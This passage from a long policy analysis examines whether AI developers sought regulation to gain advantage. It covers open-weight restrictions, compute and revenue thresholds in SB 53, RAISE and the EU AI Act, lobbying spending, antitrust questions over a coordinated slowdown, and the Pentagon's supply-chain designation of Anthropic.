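The AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further toward openness by encouraging American companies to publish open models. According to NIST, it also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. To reduce the risk of biological weapons, the plan proposed better screening of synthetic DNA orders and testing of frontier models, not limits on weights. In August, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, contrasted this policy with the previous year's debate among Washington officials over a ban (Export Compliance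 Daily's *White House Official* (2025)).

Some officials did want restrictions on Chinese models. Axios reported that in 2025 the administration considered four measures:

- adding Chinese labs to the Entity List, a trade blacklist
- issuing a security advisory to discourage the use of their models
- making American companies that host the models liable for breaches
- writing supply-chain rules against Chinese open models

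Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all four. In July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese technology companies. Zhou found that by mid-October the administration had not blacklisted any open-model company over distillation.

The White House framework of August 2026 leaves out open models and expressly disclaims any restriction on them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of an oligopoly of closed developers than of Chinese competition. If he is right, the closed developers had failed to make the government worry about open weights, and Sacks and his allies had persuaded it to worry about regulatory capture instead.

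Congress was considering narrower limits late in the year. Zhou describes the China FIREWALL Act, a House bill that would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defense bill would bar the Pentagon from using models linked to ten named Chinese companies, or models derived from them. Neither bill had become law by early December.

No American law or regulation in force by then prohibited a developer from publishing a model's weights because of weapons risk. Several states had barred DeepSeek from government devices, but for reasons of data security. The closest thing to a weapons-based rule was the EU's AI Act, which exempts open models from some paperwork but not from its duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The accompanying code of practice lists CBRN weapons among those risks. These duties make publishing a very capable model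 more burdensome in Europe but do not forbid it.

On this record, the charge of regulatory capture over open weights fails because governments did not adopt the restriction. Companies may still have gained from informal pressure. A source told Axios that the real policy was "slower and more durable" than a ban, combining procurement rules with threats of blacklisting and public criticism of companies that use Chinese models. Leicht expects officials to keep spreading doubt about open models in this way. A bank might avoid Kimi after its lawyers read the House report, and might become an Anthropic customer instead. But that pressure relied mostly on fears of China and hacking, and the House committees found that American companies were still adopting more Chinese models.

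### Critics and supporters without a closed model to sell

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in 2024 that the alarm had been premature. ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* says that some experts wanted to ban open models altogether in 2023, amid warnings such as Amodei's. Early studies by RAND and OpenAI then found that the models available at the time gave attackers little or no extra help. ITIF concluded that a ban would have been "a severe overreaction", and that governments should strengthen biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

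ITIF was probably right to oppose a ban on open models in 2023. But its evidence concerned then-current models, while Amodei had forecast a danger two to three years away. A finding that GPT-4 gave bioterrorists little help does not show that its successors would also give little. ITIF's better argument is that a ban would not have addressed the main biosecurity problems, since a person with bad intentions still needs materials and a laboratory.

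Several people who have no closed model to sell also favor limits. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wants developers to publish weights only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks, with stricter requirements for more capable models. It is particularly concerned that one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one. In 2025 Anthropic applied extra safeguards to Opus 4 because of CBRN risk. That July, DeepSeek's updated R1, an open model, scored higher than Opus 4 on combined capability benchmarks. The think tank acknowledges that those benchmarks did not measure weapons risk, but the example shows how little one cautious company can achieve alone.

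Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that all models, including open ones, pass tests for bioweapons and other dangers before anyone may sell them in the United States. The Tech Policy Press article on risk reviews argues that such tests would be ineffective unless the government also banned the models that failed. Both articles recommend something close to what would benefit Anthropic, which shows that a person can reach that position without Anthropic's financial interest, but not that Anthropic reached it for the same reasons.

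The hardest problem for restrictions on open weights is enforcement. The Tech Policy Press article quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who points out that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. As long as Chinese companies publish models a few months behind the frontier, a rule that binds only American developers can delay a determined attacker by about a few months.

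Some measures would reduce the danger without helping closed developers. Companies that make DNA to order could screen the sequences and verify who is buying them. According to the forum essay that predicted 100,000 deaths a year, serious screening could remove most of the risk from amateurs, but only until models can help with advanced bioweapons research. The essay also suggests that developers of open models filter virology out of their training data. As a rough guess, this might cut the risk only to a half or a third of its level, because an attacker could retrain the model on the missing material. Stigler's comparison of oil quotas with a tariff applies here, since a company worried mainly about epidemics should want these measures at least as much as limits on its competitors' models.

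## Rules that could burden smaller rivals

No government has banned open weights because of weapons risk, but California, New York and the European Union have imposed safety duties on the companies that build the most capable models. Sacks argues that large developers can absorb the cost of such duties and startups can't. A fixed cost does weigh more heavily on a smaller company, but the American laws mostly exempt startups, and opponents of the rules have supplied most of the money spent on AI politics.

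### How a fixed cost favors size

A law can impose the same requirements on every AI developer and still give larger ones an advantage. If a law required every developer to test its models for weapons risk, write safety reports and pay an outside auditor, and this cost $10 million a year whatever the developer's size, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance. A company with $50 million in revenue would spend 20 percent, which might be enough to put it out of business.

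If the law exempts every company with revenue below $500 million, the small company pays nothing, and the large one is slightly worse off against it than it would be without the law. Companies just above the threshold pay the largest share of their revenue, 2 percent, and that share shrinks as they grow. The largest companies therefore keep a modest advantage over medium-sized competitors. An AI company that doubles its sales every year is unlikely to turn customers away to stay exempt, though in theory one with $499 million in revenue might.

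Some costs of regulation rise with a company's size. If a review delays a new model by two months, a developer with more customers loses more sales. Fines set as a percentage of revenue take the same share from large and small companies.

The $10 million is only an illustration, and reliable public estimates of the real costs are scarce. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), five to ten American firms build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. For a company that spends $1 billion on a model, another $10 million adds 1 percent. The complaint about startups is therefore strongest against rules that also cover models well below the frontier.

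### What the laws require

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, made computing power the usual measure of which models to regulate. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares several later laws and bills that use similar thresholds. The last column of the table applies the hypothetical $10 million cost to the smallest developers that each rule would cover, though actual costs would vary by rule.

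| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties | Burden if compliance cost $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023; revoked January 2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government | No revenue exemption, so no upper limit |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations costing at least $100 million to train, and of some modified models; data centers; auditors | Safety plan, ability to shut a model down, incident reports within 72 hours, checks on data-center customers | 10% of the cheapest covered training run |
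| California SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | At most 2% of revenue for developers with the full duties |
| New York RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Same compute and revenue thresholds | Publish a safety framework, assess and reduce risks, report incidents within 72 hours | At most 2% of revenue |
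| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Basic duties above 10²³ operations; further duties above 10²⁵ or if the AI Office designates a model | Technical documents and a copyright policy; in the upper tier, also evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No revenue exemption; 20% for a developer with $50 million |

Despite SB 53's exemption, developers below the revenue line must still publish basic information about any model above the compute threshold and report serious incidents. But few small companies could afford to train such a model. By May 2026, Epoch AI had identified only three models above 10²⁶ operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS concludes that in practice SB 53 and RAISE would cover only those two developers. That count is probably too low, because developers seldom disclose how much computation they used and Epoch has to estimate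 it. Anthropic has published a compliance framework for SB 53, so it evidently expects the law to apply to it.

About 15 more models fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, within the EU's upper tier, so the EU rules are the most likely of those in the table to burden a smaller developer. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies them lets a developer go without an outside evaluator if its model resembles one already considered safe, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

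American legislators removed several of the most expensive requirements as the bills advanced. The first version of RAISE required outside evaluations, and legislators added the same requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, but neither final text includes it. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined kept SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Illinois, however, kept mandatory outside evaluations in SB 315, which it approved in 2026. CSIS finds that the strictest proposals failed and that more modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

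This fits the suspicion of the former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed, that large companies might want the law to require what they already do. It is decent evidence that industry influenced how strict the rules are. But a rule that requires little of large companies and almost nothing of small ones is unlikely to drive the small ones out.

Amodei has cited the $500 million annual revenue threshold as proof that Anthropic tries to spare startups, but startups still dispute this, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED responded that a handful of promising startups might, given that a competitive model requires billions of dollars. Both could be right, because a startup with $500 million in annual revenue is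 no longer a small business.

Anthropic has also changed the threshold it suggests. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) gave as examples a revenue cutoff of around $100 million or annual spending of around $1 billion on research or capital. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In the illustration, the auditor would cost a company just above the earlier revenue cutoff 10 percent of its revenue, compared with 2 percent for a company just above the new one. The spending test would cover a startup with rich investors and no revenue. Such a company could compete with Anthropic, but it could also afford the auditor, since $10 million would be no more than 1 percent of its research spending.

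### Do compute thresholds miss the weapons?

The most detailed criticism of these thresholds is *The LLM Mirage*, by Gupta and Reddie (2026) of the University of California, Berkeley. They argue that American policy confuses the computing power used to train a language model with the danger that someone will turn AI into a weapon. They believe this mistake leaves real dangers uncontrolled and gives influence to the companies that own the computing infrastructure.

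They trace the mistake to research showing that language models improved predictably as developers used more computing power and data. Security officials found this convenient because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and officials can license their export, while intentions are hard to measure and data is easy to copy. The same reasoning led to the chip export controls of October 2022, Executive Order 14110 and the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025. The executive order cited concerns about CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, but it covered models based on their size.

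Many military uses of AI need little computing power, so a compute threshold does not reliably catch them. Ukraine's forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun can be used to train small models to find radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. A threshold also does not reliably catch drug-discovery AI, which researchers have shown could generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds, or the strong general models, including DeepSeek-R1, that Chinese companies trained on chips that complied with American export rules.

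Gupta and Reddie also think that a policy built on a proxy is easy to reverse. The government never defined "weaponization", so nobody had to show that the danger had passed before relaxing a rule. The Commerce Department cited the burden on industry and the effect on diplomacy when it rescinded the Diffusion rule. By December 2025 the debate had turned into a negotiation over industrial advantage, and that month the Trump administration approved sales of H200-class chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

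Their argument about capture is partly that large firms can absorb the cost of reports, secure facilities and outside evaluators, while smaller laboratories and public-interest researchers often cannot. They also argue that if the rules depend on computing infrastructure that a few companies control, those companies gain influence over which evidence officials see and which risks officials take seriously.

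The claim about costs does not fit the American laws, SB 53 and RAISE, well. Their high compute threshold exempts universities and small laboratories that cannot afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. The revenue threshold then relieves smaller companies that do train such models of most or all of the remaining burden. The claim fits better with the Diffusion rule, which gave many countries quotas of computing power, and with the EU's lower thresholds.

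The second claim still holds despite the exemptions, because sparing startups from paperwork does not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from deciding what the government learns about their models. Controlling that evidence lets them set the agenda, and more independent testing would address this better than raising or lowering the threshold.

The critique of compute thresholds as a defense against weapons is partly persuasive, because small biology and chemistry models could be dangerous without approaching 10²⁶ operations. Executive Order 14110 partly accounted for this by setting a threshold of 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The military examples, such as Ukrainian drones, are less persuasive because SB 53 and RAISE mainly concern disasters that a general-purpose model might help cause. Gupta and Reddie themselves say that computing power is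 not irrelevant.

Instead, they propose testing what AI systems can do. Anyone who wanted to deploy or export advanced capabilities would have to show that those capabilities did not materially increase the risk. CAISI would design the tests, and a secure public computing facility would run them. Chipmakers and owners of large datasets would also have to provide access for testing.

That would catch more dangerous systems, but it could also burden small firms more than the laws it replaced, since a ten-person biology startup might need to pass a test that SB 53 would not require. Public testing would reduce the expense, but Gupta and Reddie admit that a central facility could become a bottleneck and favor whoever has the best access to it.

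Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. A law concerned only with weapons would probably cover those smaller models, and so would a law designed to hurt startups. California later passed SB 53, which largely does not cover smaller models. An early draft would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if less wealthy developers began to pose a catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped the provision.

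Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects today's threshold to cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, eventually including some that cannot afford to comply. A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models, because better methods let developers achieve more with less computation. Thresholds written before 2024 often failed to cover the reasoning models that followed. LawAI, a legal research group, warned California that a threshold can cover too much and too little at once, so legislators need a way to update the rules. Ball would rather regulate large companies than individual models, and SB 53's revenue threshold is a step in that direction.

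### Who lobbied, and what they spent

Most of the leading developers showed little public sign of wanting rules that would burden their rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI startups. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic then helped pass SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law.

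Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, compared with $1.76 million for OpenAI and $720,000 for Anthropic. These totals cover all lobbying, and Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI. Election spending is easier to link to AI regulation. In August 2025, opponents of state AI laws launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as an individual. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored RAISE and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

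The early commitments against regulation were about five times as large as Anthropic's donation in favor of it. Spending does not prove motive on either side, but a firm does not normally pay to defeat a rule that it expects to profit from. These figures are therefore hard to reconcile with the theory that the leading developers as a group sought regulation to protect themselves. The theory fits Anthropic better, because it spent heavily to get rules. Anthropic would also have faced the most criticism if voters came to see those rules as self-serving.

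### Who would pay for what the companies requested

The companies' proposals would burden very different groups. In 2023 Altman suggested that the government license powerful models. No government adopted the idea, but it comes closest of the proposals to the kind of barrier Stigler described. A newcomer would have needed permission before it could compete, while OpenAI already had a popular product and could afford lawyers to deal with the licensing agency. The harm to startups would have depended on how powerful a model had to be before the agency required a license.

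In June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the companies behind a letter asking Congress to require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders and keep records, as TechNews' *AI 生物安全威脅引發業界共識* (2026) reported. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the letter as a warning that AI was making bioweapons easier to create. The proposal would cost the AI companies almost nothing. Suppliers of genetic material and the laboratories that buy from them would pay, so the developers could be accused of making another industry pay for the dangers of their product. But screening would not hamper any competing AI company, so Anthropic gains no advantage over its rivals from the proposal. Screening would also make open models less dangerous, which weakens the argument for restricting them.

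OpenAI also published a plan for federal regulation that June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the plan described preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, much more fully than thresholds, methods of measurement or the bodies that would assess models. Preemption would spare every covered developer from having to comply with many state laws. The public would lose protection if Congress abolished strong state rules before the federal system worked.

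Anthropic published its own framework eight days later and took nearly the opposite position. It asked Congress not to override state law unless federal rules were at least as strict as the framework's strongest proposals, and then to override it only on the specific matters Congress had chosen to regulate. Developers would have to publish risk reports every six months, submit to independent evaluation and report serious incidents within 15 days. Fines would rise with global revenue, and the government could also block or deter dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company was trying to lock in its dominance.

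Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. This explains why the company might want protection, but the developers covered by its framework would mostly be the other members of the oligopoly.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further on 30 November, proposing five elements for federal legislation: risk assessments, compulsory testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how quickly AI can improve itself, and broader measures to slow the frontier. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer with a significantly more capable model could not use it to help build later ones.

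A waiting period hurts the leading company most, because its competitors can use the time to catch up. But they would presumably face the same wait when they reached the same level, so the leader might keep its place while everyone slowed down. The rule would not cover smaller companies until they reached the frontier. Evaluators inside the company are more like the fixed cost in the earlier calculation, though Amodei would require them only of frontier developers.

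Amodei also opposes weakening liability law. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with safety regulations. He also wants states to stay free to go further than Congress in most areas. A company looking for easy protection would be more likely to ask for a deal like the one in Ball's plan, which offers developers relief from lawsuits over customers' misuse if they accept private oversight.

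Some critics object that the proposals are too weak. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, wants a pause as soon as possible. He estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which Lifland thinks would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept it up. He expects a separate six-week delay to one of Anthropic's training runs to push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. On those figures, Anthropic's voluntary steps put little of its lead at risk.

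*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the November proposals had been received coolly outside the company. But similar ideas were already circulating. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes California proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and an updated FRONTIER Act that would set a federal minimum standard. None of these was law by early December.

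### The antitrust dispute

Sacks's accusation that the companies wanted to "form a cartel" concerned an earlier proposal. In September, Amodei (2026) suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks.

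American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If three carmakers agreed not to improve their engines for a year, they could all save on research without losing customers to one another, and drivers would get worse cars. An agreement to slow AI could work the same way. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which cartel members would also want.

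A sincere company would also need such an agreement. A developer that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful competitor, and the frontier would then advance just as fast. Sacks replies that nobody needs Washington's permission to slow down. A company can indeed slow down on its own, and Anthropic did take some small steps alone in November, but that does not stop competitors from carrying on. Whether an agreement would serve the public depends on how dangerous the extra speed is.

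*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a different objection, that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it proposed to slow down. A slowdown for everyone benefits the leading company most. Karpf does not want a free-for-all and agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. A law that set the same limits in public would meet that objection better than private talks, and Amodei asked for such a law ten weeks later.

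On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports the claim that the companies' leaders had made an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. If there were a cartel, it would harm the subscribers because they would be paying for products that improve more slowly. To win, they would have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising the same idea in public is weak evidence of one. The Supreme Court has also held since the 1960s that companies may jointly ask the government for a law without breaking antitrust rules, even if the law would hurt their competitors.

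Because of that protection, antitrust law will rarely stop companies from lobbying for rules that shut out rivals, which is a reason to take the worry about regulatory capture seriously. The protection does not cover a private agreement to hold back products.

Not all the companies thought they needed a waiver. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Ball had suggested in 2025 that a government agency or private oversight body could pass safety information between developers, who might otherwise break the law by sharing it directly. Guidance and a go-between would allow much of the safety cooperation Amodei wanted and give the companies less room to agree on anything else, but they would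 not be enough for an agreement on speed.

### Race framing as an argument against rules

While Anthropic was asking for rules, much of the industry used the contest with China to argue against them. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Gilad Abiri calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". He describes it as the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, because an extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk.

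Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to the White House in March 2025 about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told the government at the same time that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation also warned that America would lose to China without it. The ban passed the House in May 2025 but never became law. When one country drops its safeguards, its rival feels pressure to do the same. Abiri compares the result to the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction because each country is then exposed to the other's unsafe systems as well as its own.

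Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that security should come first, but he doubts that speed produces a lasting lead, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. He also disputes the assumption that rules slow innovation, arguing that clear rules often reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Nor does he think a country is safer if it races ahead without safeguards. In his view, deregulation would make disinformation and cyberattacks easier in the near term, spread the ability to make bioweapons in the medium term, and eventually lead countries to deploy systems they cannot control. He borrows this timeline from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony.

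The evidence on innovation is the weakest part. Abiri notes that much of the research on how regulation affects innovation concerns environmental rules, and one review he cites found generally small effects on competitiveness. That finding is good evidence against predictions of disaster, but it doesn't show that rules help. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months, deregulation brings little benefit, but an American safety rule may also protect against the same danger for only a few months.

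The argument that AI is a race has had considerable success in Washington. CSIS describes how the Trump administration told agencies to consider withholding AI funds from states with burdensome rules, and in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 it asked Congress to override those laws. California, New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs anyway. If the administration had blocked them, every company subject to them would have benefited, whether or not it had warned about biological weapons.

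## Government power turned on the developers

While the companies and their critics argued over rules for AI, the US government used national security powers against Anthropic. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon shut the company out of defense work, and in June a Commerce Department order led it to take its two newest models offline. Anthropic had warned more than its competitors that AI could be used as a weapon, so these cases seem to count against the theory that such warnings win favor. How strongly they count against it depends on why the government acted, what Anthropic lost and who took its place.

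### The two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, recounts the history of the Pentagon dispute in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave military users looser terms than the public and let them use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can attack people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

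In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for how much surveillance AI makes possible. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

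On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said would let him compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk implies that Claude endangers national security, while invoking the Act implies that national security depends on it.

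Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies began cutting the company off the same day. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had tested Claude for nuclear risks and helped build its nuclear classifier, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders.

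In his 2023 testimony, Amodei warned senators about what criminals and terrorists might do with AI, whereas the two uses Anthropic refused concern what the American government might do with it. So it would be inaccurate to say the government punished Anthropic for warning about biological weapons.

### What the designation means in law

Congress wrote the supply chain laws mainly to guard against sabotage, such as a foreign supplier hiding a flaw in military computer equipment. According to Lawfare, no American company was known to have been designated under them before Anthropic. The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, and differences between them decided the lawsuits.

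| | Section 3252 of the defense code | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Notice to the company | None | Normally 30 days, with a chance to respond |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
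| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, such as those for intelligence work or the command of troops. It gives the Pentagon no authority over other agencies' purchases or a contractor's unrelated business, so Hegseth's announcement went far beyond it. The Justice Department took a much narrower position in court. The law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that government lawyers said contractors could keep using Claude for other customers. Under section 3252, they could even use it as a general tool to write software for a military system.

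The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its technology chief. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that he did not object to that use.

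Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, which is odd if the government suspected the company of sabotage.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin blocked the section 3252 designation and the wider ban while the case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

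In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had backed away from its argument that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. A delivered model does not change, Anthropic cannot switch it off, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and officials had tied that distrust to the company's public statements. Lin held that the officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing.

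A month later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the broader law. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, in which he accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes each version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon will need new versions because it cannot use AI "trapped in amber". Anthropic could therefore build its own limits into a new version. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" this.

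Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law targeted deliberate, deceptive interference and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

Both rulings can stand, because the two laws define the risk differently. The courts disagree more directly about motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment. The D.C. Circuit attributed the exclusion to the refused contract term and found no link to Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Both findings have some merit. Anthropic had campaigned for regulation for years without losing its military work, so the refusal probably started the dispute. But the Pentagon could have responded to the refusal by changing suppliers, as Amodei had offered. The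 public quarrel helps explain why officials also tried to stop contractors from doing private business with Anthropic.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November. Going into December, the exclusion under the 2018 law was still in force, but Lin had struck down the exclusion under section 3252. Even a complete victory would not restore Anthropic's military business, since Lin left the Pentagon free to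 buy AI elsewhere.

### What Anthropic lost and who gained

Anthropic's most visible loss, its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, was small. The Pentagon had committed only about $2 million under the agreement, so Anthropic lost at most $198 million in possible further work. Its position on classified networks was probably worth more. In its complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, the company described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Nobody has published how much Anthropic earned from that work.

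Some of the harm to Anthropic came from outside the military. One of its partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

Anthropic's forecast of several billion dollars in lost revenue for 2026 assumed that the full ban would take effect, including the bar on contractors' private business with the company. Lin's injunction blocked most of the ban after four weeks. At a rough guess, Anthropic lost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars in government business in 2026, or at most a few percent of its revenue. The government argued that the company's rising valuation showed it had not suffered much. Lin answered that the company had held up because of her injunction.

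Anthropic's largest competitors took over the work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater" and blamed Anthropic's treatment partly on its support for regulation. Google and xAI also gained classified work that Claude might otherwise have done. Neither court found that competitors had asked for Anthropic's exclusion, and some of their employees opposed it. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists OpenAI and Google staff, acting in a personal capacity, and former military leaders among Anthropic's supporters.

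### The export order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The model shares its underlying technology with Mythos 5, a more capable cybersecurity model that Anthropic gave only to selected organizations. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the department's export control powers to send the company a letter. In the letter, which RUSI quotes, he instructed Anthropic to suspend access to both models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", which included the company's own foreign employees.

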